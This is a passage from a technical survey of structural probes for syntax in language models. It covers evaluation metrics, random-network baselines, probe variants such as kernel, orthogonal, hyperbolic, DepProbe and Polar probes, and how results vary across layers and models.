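A high distance correlation does not guarantee a good tree. Suppose that a probe predicts every distance in the sentence about the chef exactly, except that it predicts 2.1 for words one edge apart. These pairs now rank just behind the pairs that are two edges apart, so the minimum spanning tree connects words two edges apart first. This links all the words at even depths into one group and all the words at odd depths into another. One true edge then joins the two groups, so the tree contains only 1 of the 10 true edges. The distance correlation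 is still 0.88, because the longer distances remain in the right order. The case is artificial, but that correlation is slightly higher than any that Hewitt and Manning reported for BERT.

A probe can recover every tree perfectly without capturing longer distances. If it puts all directly connected words at distance 1 and all other pairs at distance 2, it gives words two edges apart the same distance as words eight edges apart.

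*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a parser that uses the same kind of matrix but a different loss. The parser's loss compares the total length of the true tree with that of the predicted spanning tree, so it can reach zero if the matrix merely separates near words from far ones. On multilingual BERT, the parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine.

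The paper then replaced each method's distances with distances measured along its predicted tree, much as in the table above. The average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. The paper tentatively recommended UUAS because researchers understand it better and those who propose a new score must justify it. That recommendation is reasonable for testing whether trees are decodable. But Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis concerns the distance between every pair of words in a sentence, and UUAS uses the distances only to choose edges. The correlation tests the hypothesis more directly, so a study of the geometry of hidden states needs both scores.

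### The 2019 baselines

Hewitt and Manning wanted baselines with features that would help to train a parser, but that could not parse by themselves. They used four.

The chain joins each word to the next without using a probe. Its UUAS is 48.9 because almost half of the dependency edges in English connect neighbouring words, such as an article and its noun. A model that encoded only word positions could achieve the same score, so a probe score of 50 is no evidence of syntax beyond word order.

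The context-free baseline trains a probe on the word vectors that ELMo computes from spelling, before its recurrent layers add context. These vectors contain no information about a word's position in the sentence. The probe can learn that articles tend to be close to nouns in the tree, but it can't identify which noun a particular article belongs to. The spanning tree also joins the copies of any repeated word, usually wrongly, because their vectors are identical and the distance between them is 0. The UUAS of 26.8 shows that a probe cannot recover the trees from knowledge of the words and training on correct trees alone.

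The distance-weighted baseline adds context by a fixed rule. It replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the context-free vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve at each step away from that word. For *cat* in the mouse sentence, *the* and *moves* have half the weight of *cat*, *by* has a quarter and *mouse* has an eighth. Nearby words therefore have similar vectors, which gives the probe some access to word order. This baseline reached a UUAS of 51.7, less than three points above the chain, so mixing in neighbouring words is not enough to recover the trees either.

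For the last baseline, Hewitt and Manning passed the context-free vectors through a recurrent layer with random, untrained weights. Like ELMo's layers, it ran in both directions, and it had the same number of dimensions. A probe on this network reached a UUAS of 59.8. They inspected the resulting trees and found that most of the improvement over the chain came from simple departures from it. The score is still almost 11 points higher than the chain's, so any claim about a trained network has to be judged against it.

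### The founding result

The table gives Hewitt and Manning's results on the Penn Treebank test set. These results established the method, but they cover only models from 2018. Researchers have since probed models with tens of billions of parameters.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root accuracy (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain (no probe) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
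| Context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Distance-weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

All the trained models beat all the baselines on every score. BERT-large is better than BERT-base, which is slightly better than ELMo except on the depth correlation, where they tie. The best layer of BERT-large is layer 15 for UUAS and layer 16 for the other three scores.

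The reference points for the depth results differ from those for the distance results. The chain rarely finds the root because it always picks the first word, which is seldom correct in English. The context-free vectors, which have the lowest UUAS, find the root in more than half of the sentences. The root is usually a verb, so a probe can often find it by learning which words tend to be main verbs. Averaging in the neighbouring words doesn't improve either depth score. The random network is again the strongest baseline, with a root accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 86.5% to 90.1% for the trained models.

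### Why the gap matters more than the score

A probe's UUAS on a trained model includes edges that the probe could recover without anything the language model learned from text. Some are easy because they connect neighbouring words. Others can be predicted from the words and their rough order, which the probe learns to use by training on thousands of correct trees. Only the remaining edges can be due to the language model's training. The random network receives the same words in the same order, and its probe trains on the same trees, so that probe's score estimates how much of the UUAS does not depend on the language model's training.

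The probe scores higher on the trained models than on the random network, by 17.2 points for ELMo, 20.0 for BERT-base and 22.7 for BERT-large. It misses 40.2% of edges on the random network and 17.5% on BERT-large. These differences are the evidence that training on text made syntax more decodable. BERT-large's raw score of 82.5 could not establish that alone, because the probe might have achieved most of it without the training.

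The comparison is cleanest for ELMo, because the random network has the same input vectors and the same kind of recurrent layer. BERT is a transformer with its own word vectors, so its gap could partly reflect the difference in architecture. To address this, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, used a partly randomized transformer as the baseline. They kept multilingual BERT's trained vectors for word pieces and positions, and replaced the weights of its attention layers with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. On the English Universal Dependencies data, the chain scored 41.5, the random transformer 57.4 and the trained model 80.1. The gap of almost 23 points is close to the 2019 gap, so the advantage of training does not depend on using a recurrent baseline.

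The strongest baseline depends on the language and the metric. Chi and colleagues tested 11 languages, and in four of them (Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese) the chain had a higher UUAS than the random transformer. They therefore reported each language's improvement over whichever baseline was stronger. On the distance correlation, the random transformer scored higher than the chain in all 11 languages.

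Raw scores can also mislead researchers who compare how well a model represents the syntax of different languages. The probe's UUAS was 81.3 for French and 66.3 for Chinese, but much of that 15-point gap existed before the attention layers had learned anything. The improvement over the stronger baseline was 20.1 points for French and 22.1 for Chinese.

### What a random network provides

Even a network with random weights can help a probe. Hewitt and Manning took the idea of using one as a baseline from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018). *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* tested how much linguistic information fits into one vector for a whole sentence. One task was to classify sentences by the maximum depth of their trees. Always choosing the most common class was right 17.9% of the time. A classifier given the average of the word vectors reached 37.1%, and one given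 vectors from an untrained recurrent network reached 46.2%. The same architecture scored lower when trained to reproduce its input or to predict the next sentence.

Conneau and colleagues explained that the untrained network still receives trained word vectors, and that repeatedly multiplying them by a random matrix preserves some information about each word's position. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the untrained network also helped a classifier reach 73.3% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) at detecting sentences in which a random noun or verb had been replaced. Information about word position should not help with that task.

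Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, looked more closely at what random networks preserve. They trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from one hidden state of an LSTM. The classifiers did better on untrained LSTMs than on any trained ones. A random network mixes words together without discarding much, so a hidden state is a record of the words around it. Training replaces some of this record with other information.

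A probe can exploit that record by memorising which combinations of words go with which labels. Zhang and Bowman tested this with supertags, labels that specify how a word combines with its neighbours and largely determine the parse. Classifiers trained on all the labelled sentences reached 93.0% accuracy on the first layer of the best language model and about 85% on the first layer of an untrained LSTM. With only 1% of the sentences, accuracy was 83.9% for the language model but about 61% for the untrained LSTM, slightly below the score for giving every word its most frequent tag. Memorising combinations of words requires many examples, but a classifier using the trained model's hidden states could learn the labels from few.

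The gap therefore depends on the amount of data used to train the probe as well as the language model. Reducing the data here widened the gap from about 8 points to about 22. Zhang and Bowman's classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and could memorise more easily than a linear probe, so the effect may be smaller for structural probes. This would be easy to measure by training the probe on 1%, 10% and all of the treebank, for both the trained and the random network. Using several random networks would also show how much the baseline varies. Zhang and Bowman used two, and their first-layer scores with the full data differed by only 0.1 points.

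Even if a probe scores much higher on a trained model than on a random network, it may be relying on cues such as part of speech, which the trained model may encode more clearly. But better encoding of neighbouring words can't explain the gap, at least for the LSTMs that Zhang and Bowman tested, because those LSTMs encoded neighbouring words less accurately after training.

### The raw-activation baseline

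*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used another kind of baseline, which keeps the trained language model but removes the probe. The predicted distances are therefore the raw squared distances between hidden states, like those in the worked example with *The cat chased mice*. The minimum spanning tree built from these distances shows how much syntax is visible in the hidden states without a probe.

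Overall, trained probes recovered edges far more accurately than raw distances did, but the two were about equally accurate for edges whose head was ten steps below the root. They also matched on the innermost clause of sentences such as *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*. The paper suggests that raw distances do so well there because the subject, *fox*, is next to its verb, *protects*. A probe's success on such a pair is weak evidence of syntax, even when the clause is deeply embedded.

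The paper also included two baselines that use no hidden states. One adds a little random noise to the linear distance between two words, which makes it a variant of the chain. The other assigns random distances. If all pairs of words are equally likely to be joined, the expected UUAS for a sentence of n words is 2/n, or 10% for 20 words, because the tree contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs.

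Researchers also have to train the same probe on the same model with random weights before they can attribute an improvement over these baselines to the language model's training. Beating raw distances shows only that training the probe's matrix helped, and a probe on an untrained model might beat them too.

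## Choosing another form of probe

Hewitt and Manning's distance probe combines a linear map, a squared Euclidean distance and a loss computed over every pair of words. It recovers neither the direction nor the type of an edge. Later researchers have changed each of these features. Some of their probes test a different claim about the hidden states. Others can make only predictions that the original could also make, but training leads them to different ones, so a higher score means something different for each kind of probe.

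### The perceptron probe

The parser that *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared with the structural probe has the same matrix B, but its loss comes from the structured perceptron, a dependency-parsing method from 2005. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) therefore calls this variant the perceptron probe. If δᵢⱼ is the predicted distance between words i and j, and T is the true tree, the loss for a sentence is

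Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈T δᵢⱼ − min_T′ Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈T′ δᵢⱼ

where T′ ranges over all trees that connect the words. The first sum is the predicted length of the true tree, and the second is the length of the minimum spanning tree. The difference is zero when the true tree is a minimum spanning tree, and positive otherwise.

The example with *The cat chased mice* shows how this changes training. Training shrinks a weight w on a coordinate that marks nouns. While the spanning tree is still wrong, its length is 5 + 9w² and the true tree's is 3 + 27w², so the perceptron loss is the difference between the two, 18w² − 2. Training stops when this loss reaches zero at w = 1/3, where each true edge has a predicted length of 2 instead of 1. With the structural probe's loss, training keeps shrinking w towards 0, where every distance is correct.

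On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages (by 11.1 points in English) but the lower distance correlation in all nine. Its correlation was especially poor in Japanese and Arabic, perhaps because sentences in those treebanks are longer. That would fit the loss, which doesn't constrain the order of distant pairs, since long sentences contain more of them.

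The perceptron probe tests whether some linear map makes the true edges the shortest way to connect the words. This is a weaker claim than Hewitt and Manning's, which concerns the distances between all pairs of words. The English result shows that a structural probe can miss many edges that a linear map of the same size could recover, so its UUAS is a poor estimate of how many edges are linearly decodable. But the paper did not train either probe on hidden states from an untrained network, so it is unclear how many of the extra edges depend on what BERT learned.

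This loss is zero when every entry of B is zero, so it's safer to choose the stopping point by UUAS on the development sentences than by the loss alone.

### The kernel probe

White and colleagues saw no reason why a model should store syntax in a form that a linear map can read. They wanted a non-linear probe with no extra parameters, because a comparison between a small linear probe and a large neural one would be unfair. They used kernels. A kernel κ is a function that gives the inner product of two vectors after some transformation, without computing the transformation itself. The squared distance between the transformed vectors is then

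κ(hᵢ, hᵢ) − 2κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) + κ(hⱼ, hⱼ)

With the linear kernel, (Bhᵢ)ᵀ(Bhⱼ), this is the original probe. White and colleagues also tried polynomial and sigmoid kernels and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²), where σ is a scaling factor. The RBF kernel gives a squared distance of

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

They tested the probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT.

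| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF kernel's gains in UUAS were statistically significant in all six languages. The polynomial kernel beat the linear one only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel was worse in all six.

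White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and suggested that the RBF kernel helps because it resembles BERT's attention. In attention, the weight that one word gives another is proportional to exp((Khᵢ)ᵀ(Qhⱼ)/√d), where K and Q are learned matrices and d is the number of dimensions they map to. If all the vectors Bhᵢ have length 1 and σ² is √d, the RBF kernel is proportional to exp((Bhᵢ)ᵀ(Bhⱼ)/√d), which has the same form. BERT could then easily attend to words that are close in the tree. The comparison replaces two matrices with one and assumes vectors of equal length, and White and colleagues did not test whether BERT approximately meets these conditions.

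The RBF scores do not support the conclusion about non-linear encoding. The RBF distance rises whenever ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ rises, so for any B it ranks the word pairs in the same order as the linear probe. The spanning tree and the distance correlation depend only on this order, so a linear probe that used the RBF probe's B would get identical scores. The kernel must have helped by leading training to a better B, perhaps together with the penalties that White and colleagues added to keep the entries or the rank of BᵀB small.

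This may be because, as White and colleagues also pointed out, the squared RBF distance cannot exceed 2 and barely changes for pairs that are already far apart, so training concentrates on nearby words. Like the perceptron loss, the RBF kernel in effect favours edges over long distances.

The polynomial kernel is a fairer test of non-linearity because it can change the order of the distances, but its results were mixed. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* applies non-linear functions directly to each mapped vector, for example by raising its coordinates to a power, which can also change the order. The paper's radial function, as printed, turns each word into a single number, exp(−‖Bhᵢ‖²/2σ²). This places all the words on a line, so their minimum spanning tree is always a chain.

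### The orthogonal probe

Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a space without changing distances, and D only stretches it along its axes. U acts last, so it has no effect on the predicted distance, which becomes

‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here s is the vector of stretching factors from D, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained V and s directly, with a penalty that keeps V close to orthogonal.

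The orthogonal probe can express the same distances as the original, so the two should score about the same. On BERT-large, the distance correlation was 0.842 for the orthogonal probe and 0.843 for the original, and UUAS was 82.5 and 82.3, respectively. The orthogonal probe's advantage is that its scaling vector s shows how much each rotated dimension contributes. Most entries of s shrank almost to zero during training, leaving 189 of 1,024 dimensions for tree distance and 137 for depth.

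These counts depend on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose, so no single count should be reported as the size of BERT's syntactic subspace. With a penalty on the size of s, 76 dimensions gave a distance correlation of 0.835, and 14 gave 0.746. A single dimension gave a depth correlation of 0.822.

The orthogonal probe can use one rotation V for several tasks, each with its own s, so it can also test whether a model stores different kinds of information separately. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained it jointly on dependency trees, word positions, random trees and WordNet, a database that arranges nouns and verbs from general to specific. In layer 16, tree distance used 126 dimensions and WordNet distance used 131, with none in common. Tree distance shared 23 dimensions with linear distance, which they attributed to word positions often predicting dependency edges. The separation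 between syntax and WordNet almost disappeared in the top layer. Joint training on all eight objectives lowered the UUAS to 79.0.

The orthogonal probe was slightly worse than the original at memorising random trees. On the training trees, its distance correlation was 0.220 compared with 0.242 for the original, and its depth correlation was 0.136 compared with 0.206. The two probes can express the same functions, so this difference must come from training.

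### The hyperbolic probe

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses a probe that measures distance in hyperbolic space instead of Euclidean space. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with radius, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth, so a tree has more room to spread out. The probe uses the Poincaré ball, a model that fits all of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. Distance from the centre grows without limit towards the edge.

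Their probe multiplies each hidden state by a matrix P to get a vector v of 64 numbers. It then moves v into the ball at the point tanh(‖v‖) v/‖v‖. The distance between two points x and y in the ball is

d(x, y) = 2 tanh⁻¹(‖(−x) ⊕ y‖)

where ⊕ is the ball's version of addition. Training fits the square of this distance to the tree distance. A second matrix inside the ball makes training more stable but, as Chen and colleagues noted, is redundant in theory.

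Chen and colleagues' hyperbolic probe scored a UUAS of 83.7 on layer 7 of BERT-base, compared with 79.8 for Hewitt and Manning's Euclidean probe. On layer 16 of BERT-large, it scored 85.9 compared with 81.7, and its distance correlation was 0.90 compared with 0.87. Its advantage was greatest at low ranks and was also larger for long sentences. When Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, the scores approached those of the Euclidean probe. They suggested that Euclidean probes may underestimate BERT's knowledge of syntax, but did not conclude that its syntax is hyperbolic.

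Chen and colleagues argued that their probe was more sensitive to syntax without being a better parser, because it scored no higher than the original on vectors without syntax. On ELMo's context-free vectors, for example, its UUAS was 25.8, and the original's was 26.8. But they did not test Hewitt and Manning's strongest baseline, the random recurrent network, on which a linear probe reaches 59.8 and a more flexible probe might score higher.

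The depth results are another reason for caution. A vector of length r ends up 2r from the centre of the ball. The predicted depth is the square of this distance, 4‖Phᵢ‖², which is Hewitt and Manning's depth probe with B = 2P. (The redundant matrix only changes which matrix replaces P.) Root accuracy on BERT-base nevertheless rose from 88.0% to 91.3%. The curvature can't have caused this, because the two probes have the same formula for depth. Differences in training may therefore also explain part of the gain in UUAS.

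### DepProbe

None of these variants predicts the type of an edge. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) introduced DepProbe, which does. It keeps the distance matrix B and adds a matrix L with one row for each of the 37 relations in Universal Dependencies, including "root". For each word, softmax(Lhᵢ) gives the probability of each possible relation between the word and its head.

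DepProbe builds a tree by starting from the word most likely to be the root and repeatedly attaching the closest word not yet in the tree. It gives each new word its most probable label other than "root". All edges point away from the root, so DepProbe doesn't need a depth probe. Choosing the wrong root reverses only the edges between the wrong root and the right one. In the chef sentence, choosing *ran* would reverse the edges from *was* to *chef* and from *chef* to *ran*.

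Because DepProbe predicts complete trees, it can be scored like a parser. Using multilingual BERT, it averaged a UAS of 67 across 13 languages and a labelled attachment score (LAS), which also requires the correct label, of 60. A full parser that also adjusted BERT's weights reached 91 and 88, but it had 183 million trainable parameters, compared with DepProbe's 127,000. These scores include punctuation, which most probing studies leave out. An earlier probe that combined distance and depth matrices had a UAS three points higher than DepProbe's. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier probe's more complex method of searching for a tree.

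L takes one hidden state at a time, so it tests whether a word's state indicates the word's role, not whether it identifies the word's head. For many words the role is easy to guess. *The* is almost always a determiner, and DepProbe labelled most function words about as well as the full parser. It was much weaker on relations such as clausal subjects, which can involve many different words. A study should therefore report accuracy for each relation and compare it with a baseline. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) used three baselines for DepProbe: multilingual BERT's context-free vectors, the same architecture with all its weights randomised, and a version with everything randomised except the trained context-free vectors.

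DepProbe can also help researchers choose which language's treebank to train a parser on when the parser will be used on another language. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues estimated that using DepProbe's LAS to choose between two treebanks would lead to the better one 94% of the time.

### The Polar Probe

In *The cat chases the mouse*, both nouns are one edge from the verb and have the same depth, so distance and depth do not show which animal is chasing the other. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the distance between two words' vectors shows whether the words are syntactically related, and that the direction from one vector to the other shows the type of relation and which word is the head.

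Their Polar Probe uses one matrix B for both. For two connected words, let the edge vector s be the difference between their hidden states. The angular loss compares pairs of edge vectors from the treebank:

L_A = average over pairs (s, s′) of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − 1[same type])²

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The term 1[same type] is 1 if the two edges have the same relation and 0 otherwise. Training therefore lines up all the subject edges, for example, and turns them at right angles to the object edges. The full objective adds this to L_S, the original distance loss:

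minimise L_S + λL_A

Diego-Simón and colleagues set λ to 10. After training, they averaged the mapped edge vectors of each type to get a prototype for that type. They assigned each new edge the type whose prototype had the largest absolute cosine with it. They then used the sign of that cosine to determine which word is the head.

They trained the probe on the English Web Treebank. It worked best at layer 16 in all three models they examined in detail, with an LAS of 70.2 on BERT-large, 62.9 on Llama-2-7B and 60.6 on Mistral-7B. On Llama-2, this was about 90% higher than the structural probe's LAS. The UUAS was about the same for both probes, so the angular loss added types and directions without recovering more edges. About 128 dimensions were enough for the probe.

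To test the angles separately, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well the cosine between two edges separates pairs of the same type from pairs of different types. The Polar Probe scored 95%, the raw hidden states 80% and the structural probe 74%, where chance is 50%. They suggested that the raw states do well because words of the same part of speech cluster together. An edge from a noun to a verb then already points in a different direction from an edge between a noun and an article. Some of the Polar Probe's score probably comes from the same clustering.

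A Polar Probe on a randomly initialised model scored 50%, which shows that the probe could not learn the types from arbitrary vectors. But this is a weaker baseline than Chi and colleagues' random transformer, which kept the trained word vectors, because here the word vectors were random too.

The two losses can't both reach zero. In *big red dog*, both adjectives have the same relation to *dog*. If edges of the same type always pointed the same way and had length 1, *big* and *red* would lie at the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2, so the polar code can only be approximate. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that the probe still makes errors on sentences with attractors.

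### How simple a probe should be

Researchers who prefer linear probes want their results to describe the model's geometry. Diego-Simón and colleagues adopted a definition common in neuroscience, under which a network represents something only if a linear readout can recover it. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) adds a practical test of a good probe, which should score low on context-free vectors and high on contextual ones.

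Chen and colleagues showed how a probe can fail this test. They added a GRU, a recurrent layer that reads the whole sentence, between the hidden states and the Euclidean probe. The table gives the UUAS with and without the GRU, for probes trained on distance and depth together.

| Vectors | Linear probe | With recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, context-free | 20.1 | 68.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 87.8 |
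| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 79.3 |

The recurrent layer learned to parse from the treebank, so the higher scores are much less informative about the models. BERT-base's lead over context-free vectors fell from 53.7 points to 10.9, and BERT-base dropped below ELMo.

White and colleagues disagreed and called the restriction to linear maps arbitrary. Tiago Pimentel, one of their co-authors, has used information theory to argue, with other colleagues, that a weak probe only underestimates the information in the hidden states. There is also a case for matching the probe to the model, which processes its own hidden states with non-linear steps and so may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

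A researcher who only wants to know whether syntax can be decoded from hidden states can reasonably use a stronger probe. But if the claim is about the geometry of those states, the restriction on the probe is part of the hypothesis, and a stronger probe tests a different hypothesis.

Linearity also matters less than whether the probe can combine information from different words. The kernel and hyperbolic probes are non-linear, but like the original probe they predict each distance from only two hidden states, so they cannot parse a sentence as the recurrent layer does. They could still exploit the information about nearby words that even an untrained network's hidden states contain. The studies that introduced the perceptron, kernel and hyperbolic probes did not test them on untrained networks, so these probes' higher scores do not yet show that the original probe underestimates what language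 models learn about syntax.

The table matches each probe to the question it suits best.

| Question | Probe | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Do distances between all the words match the tree? | Original structural probe | Distance correlation and UUAS |
| How many tree edges can a linear map recover? | Perceptron probe | UUAS on the trained model and on an untrained one |
| Does a non-linear map recover edges that a linear one misses? | Polynomial kernel probe (an RBF kernel cannot answer this) | UUAS for both kernels, with the same penalties in training |
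| Which dimensions encode syntax, and what else do they encode? | Orthogonal probe | Number of dimensions at several levels of accuracy, and overlap between tasks |
| Does a curved space fit the trees better? | Hyperbolic probe | Scores next to a Euclidean probe of the same rank and training |
| Can a linear probe recover a complete labelled tree? | DepProbe | LAS, and accuracy for each relation |
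| Does the direction between two words' vectors encode their relation? | Polar Probe | LAS, and how well angles separate relation types |

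## What probes recover across layers, models, languages and grammars

UUAS depends on the treebank, the probe and the training settings as well as the language model, so a ranking of models is only meaningful when the other three stay the same. In the most recent comparison of this kind, Vigneaux and colleagues trained rank-64 distance probes on the Penn Treebank for five models and reported the reading point with the highest UUAS on the development sentences for each model.

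| Model | Words each state can draw on | Layers | Best reading point | Peak UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Both sides | 12 | Layer 8, after attention | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Both sides | 12 | End of layer 9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | Left only | 28 | End of layer 8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-2-base | Left only | 12 | Layer 8, after attention | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | Both sides | 22 | Layer 15, after attention | 76.2 |

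BERT-base, the oldest of the five models, scores highest. GPT-J has about 50 times as many parameters but scores three points lower, and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, scores lowest. Because there is only one probe per reading point, the differences of at most 1.2 points between DeBERTa, GPT-J and GPT-2 could be due to chance.

The five models are more alike in which relations a probe recovers. On BERT-base, passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions such as *as well as* are among the easiest, and adverbial clauses are among the hardest. Linear distance is a better guide to difficulty than frequency. The test section contains similar numbers of passive auxiliaries (435) and adverbial clauses (372), but nine in ten passive auxiliaries are within two words of their verb, compared with 17 words for adverbial clauses. In all five models, accuracy falls steeply over the first few words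 of distance and then levels off.

### Why a larger model need not score higher

Training a language model to predict words does not reward it for arranging its hidden states so that a linear map can recover a tree. A larger model may therefore predict words better while encoding syntax in a form that suits the probe less well. Probe size is unlikely to explain GPT-J's weaker results, because a rank-64 probe on its 4,096-dimensional hidden states has 262,144 parameters, more than five times as many as the probe on BERT-base.

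Left-to-right models also have a limit that more training can't remove, because they compute each word's hidden state from only that word and the ones before it. Compare *The old man slept* with *The old man the boats*, where *the old* are people and *man* is the verb. GPT-2 computes the same hidden states for the first three words in both sentences, so the probe predicts the same distances between them. But *The* attaches to *man* in the first sentence and to *old* in the second, so at least one of the two predicted trees must contain a wrong edge.

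Such sentences are rare, but a milder version of the problem is common. *The* and *school* are one edge apart in *the school closed* but two edges apart in *the school bus closed*, where both attach to *bus*. A left-to-right model has the same states for *the* and *school* in both sentences, so no probe can get both distances right. A probe can still recover both trees, because the state for *bus* can lie closer to each of the other two words than they lie to each other. This limit should therefore lower the distance correlation more than the UUAS. Nouns that modify other nouns, as *school* modifies *bus*, account for about 9% of the edges in the training sections of the Penn Treebank.

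The limit can't explain the whole ranking, because ModernBERT uses context from both sides of each word and still scores below GPT-2. The models also represent word order differently. BERT and GPT-2 add position vectors to the initial hidden states, while ModernBERT and GPT-J encode position only within attention. Position helps a probe, because almost half of English dependency edges connect neighbouring words. Position vectors could therefore explain part of BERT's advantage over ModernBERT, but GPT-J does at least as well as GPT-2 without them. The five models differ in too many other ways, including their training text, for the comparison to isolate a cause.

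### Larger open-weight models

Chen and Chin trained probes on 13 left-to-right models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On the validation set of the English Web Treebank, the models' best layers reached a UUAS of 56 to 67 and a distance correlation of 0.65 to 0.76. Chi and colleagues reported a UUAS of 80.1 and a distance correlation of 0.82 for multilingual BERT, which has 110 million parameters, on English Universal Dependencies.

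That gap of at least 13 points can't be attributed to the models alone, because the two studies prepared the hidden states differently and used different training settings. Chen and Chin also gave no scores for a chain or an untrained network, since their experiment only needed to compare sentences under the same probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues provide better evidence because they applied the Polar Probe to three models with the same treebank and procedure. BERT-large also scored higher in their study than Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are many times its size.

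These comparisons show only that syntax is no easier to recover from newer models with a linear map, not that newer models have learned less of it. They also leave out many of the models in use today. Chen and Chin tested only base models, which have not had the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They tested no mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, and no models with more than 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't probe models that companies offer only through an interface, because a probe needs the hidden states.

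Direct comparisons between types of model are also scarce. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, which covers papers up to July 2025, 59% of studies examined only models that read in both directions, 28% examined only left-to-right models, and 13% examined both.

### The rise and fall across layers

Probe scores usually rise with depth to a peak or plateau in the middle layers and then fall. Chi and colleagues found the peak at layer 7 or 8 of multilingual BERT's 12 layers in all the languages they examined. Chen and Chin found a plateau in the middle and a moderate decline near the output in all 13 of their models. Graichen and colleagues collected 56 studies that report where probing for syntax works best, and the middle layers were the most common result.

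The best layer for probing syntax lies at different relative depths in different models. In Vigneaux and colleagues' comparison, it was roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through BERT, DeBERTa, ModernBERT and GPT-2, but less than a third of the way through GPT-J. A researcher who reuses a layer number, or even a relative depth, from one model on another may miss the best layer.

The rise makes sense because each attention step can build on what earlier steps gathered from other words. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes recover edges between distant words better from deeper layers, which fits this explanation.

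The fall is harder to explain, but plausibly happens because the last layers prepare the model's prediction. By the end of GPT-2, the hidden state for *ran* is used to predict the next word, and the place of *ran* in the tree matters only as far as it helps with that prediction. The hidden state might then hold less information about the tree, or hold it in a form that a linear map recovers less well. None of these studies tests this explanation.

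Syntactic information may extend beyond the middle layers, even though probes score low on the last ones. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained probes on each layer of multilingual BERT and on a weighted average of all its layers, with weights learned together with the probe. The average generally did best, which suggests that different layers hold partly different information about the tree. But the model can't use this average, because each layer takes only the current running vector as input.

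### Small phrases before whole sentences

*Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of a tree become decodable first, which a profile of total scores doesn't show. It separates each tree's macro-structure, the edges between the root verb and its direct dependents, from its micro-structures, the edges inside the phrases that attach to the verb. In *The concert caused a major stir*, the macro-structure links *caused* to *concert* and *stir*. One micro-structure links *The* to *concert*, and another links *a* and *major* to *stir*.

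Someya and colleagues first combined the hidden states of each word from the bottom of the network up to layer ℓ:

mᵢ(ℓ) = γ Σₖ wₖ hᵢ(k), for k = 0 to ℓ

where hᵢ(k) is the hidden state of word i at layer k, the weights wₖ are positive and sum to 1, and γ is a scaling factor. They trained a distance probe on these combined vectors for every ℓ and built the full spanning tree. They then computed a separate UUAS, S(ℓ), for each part of the tree. The expected layer, a measure that Tenney, Das and Pavlick introduced in 2019, is the average layer number weighted by the improvement at each layer:

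E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

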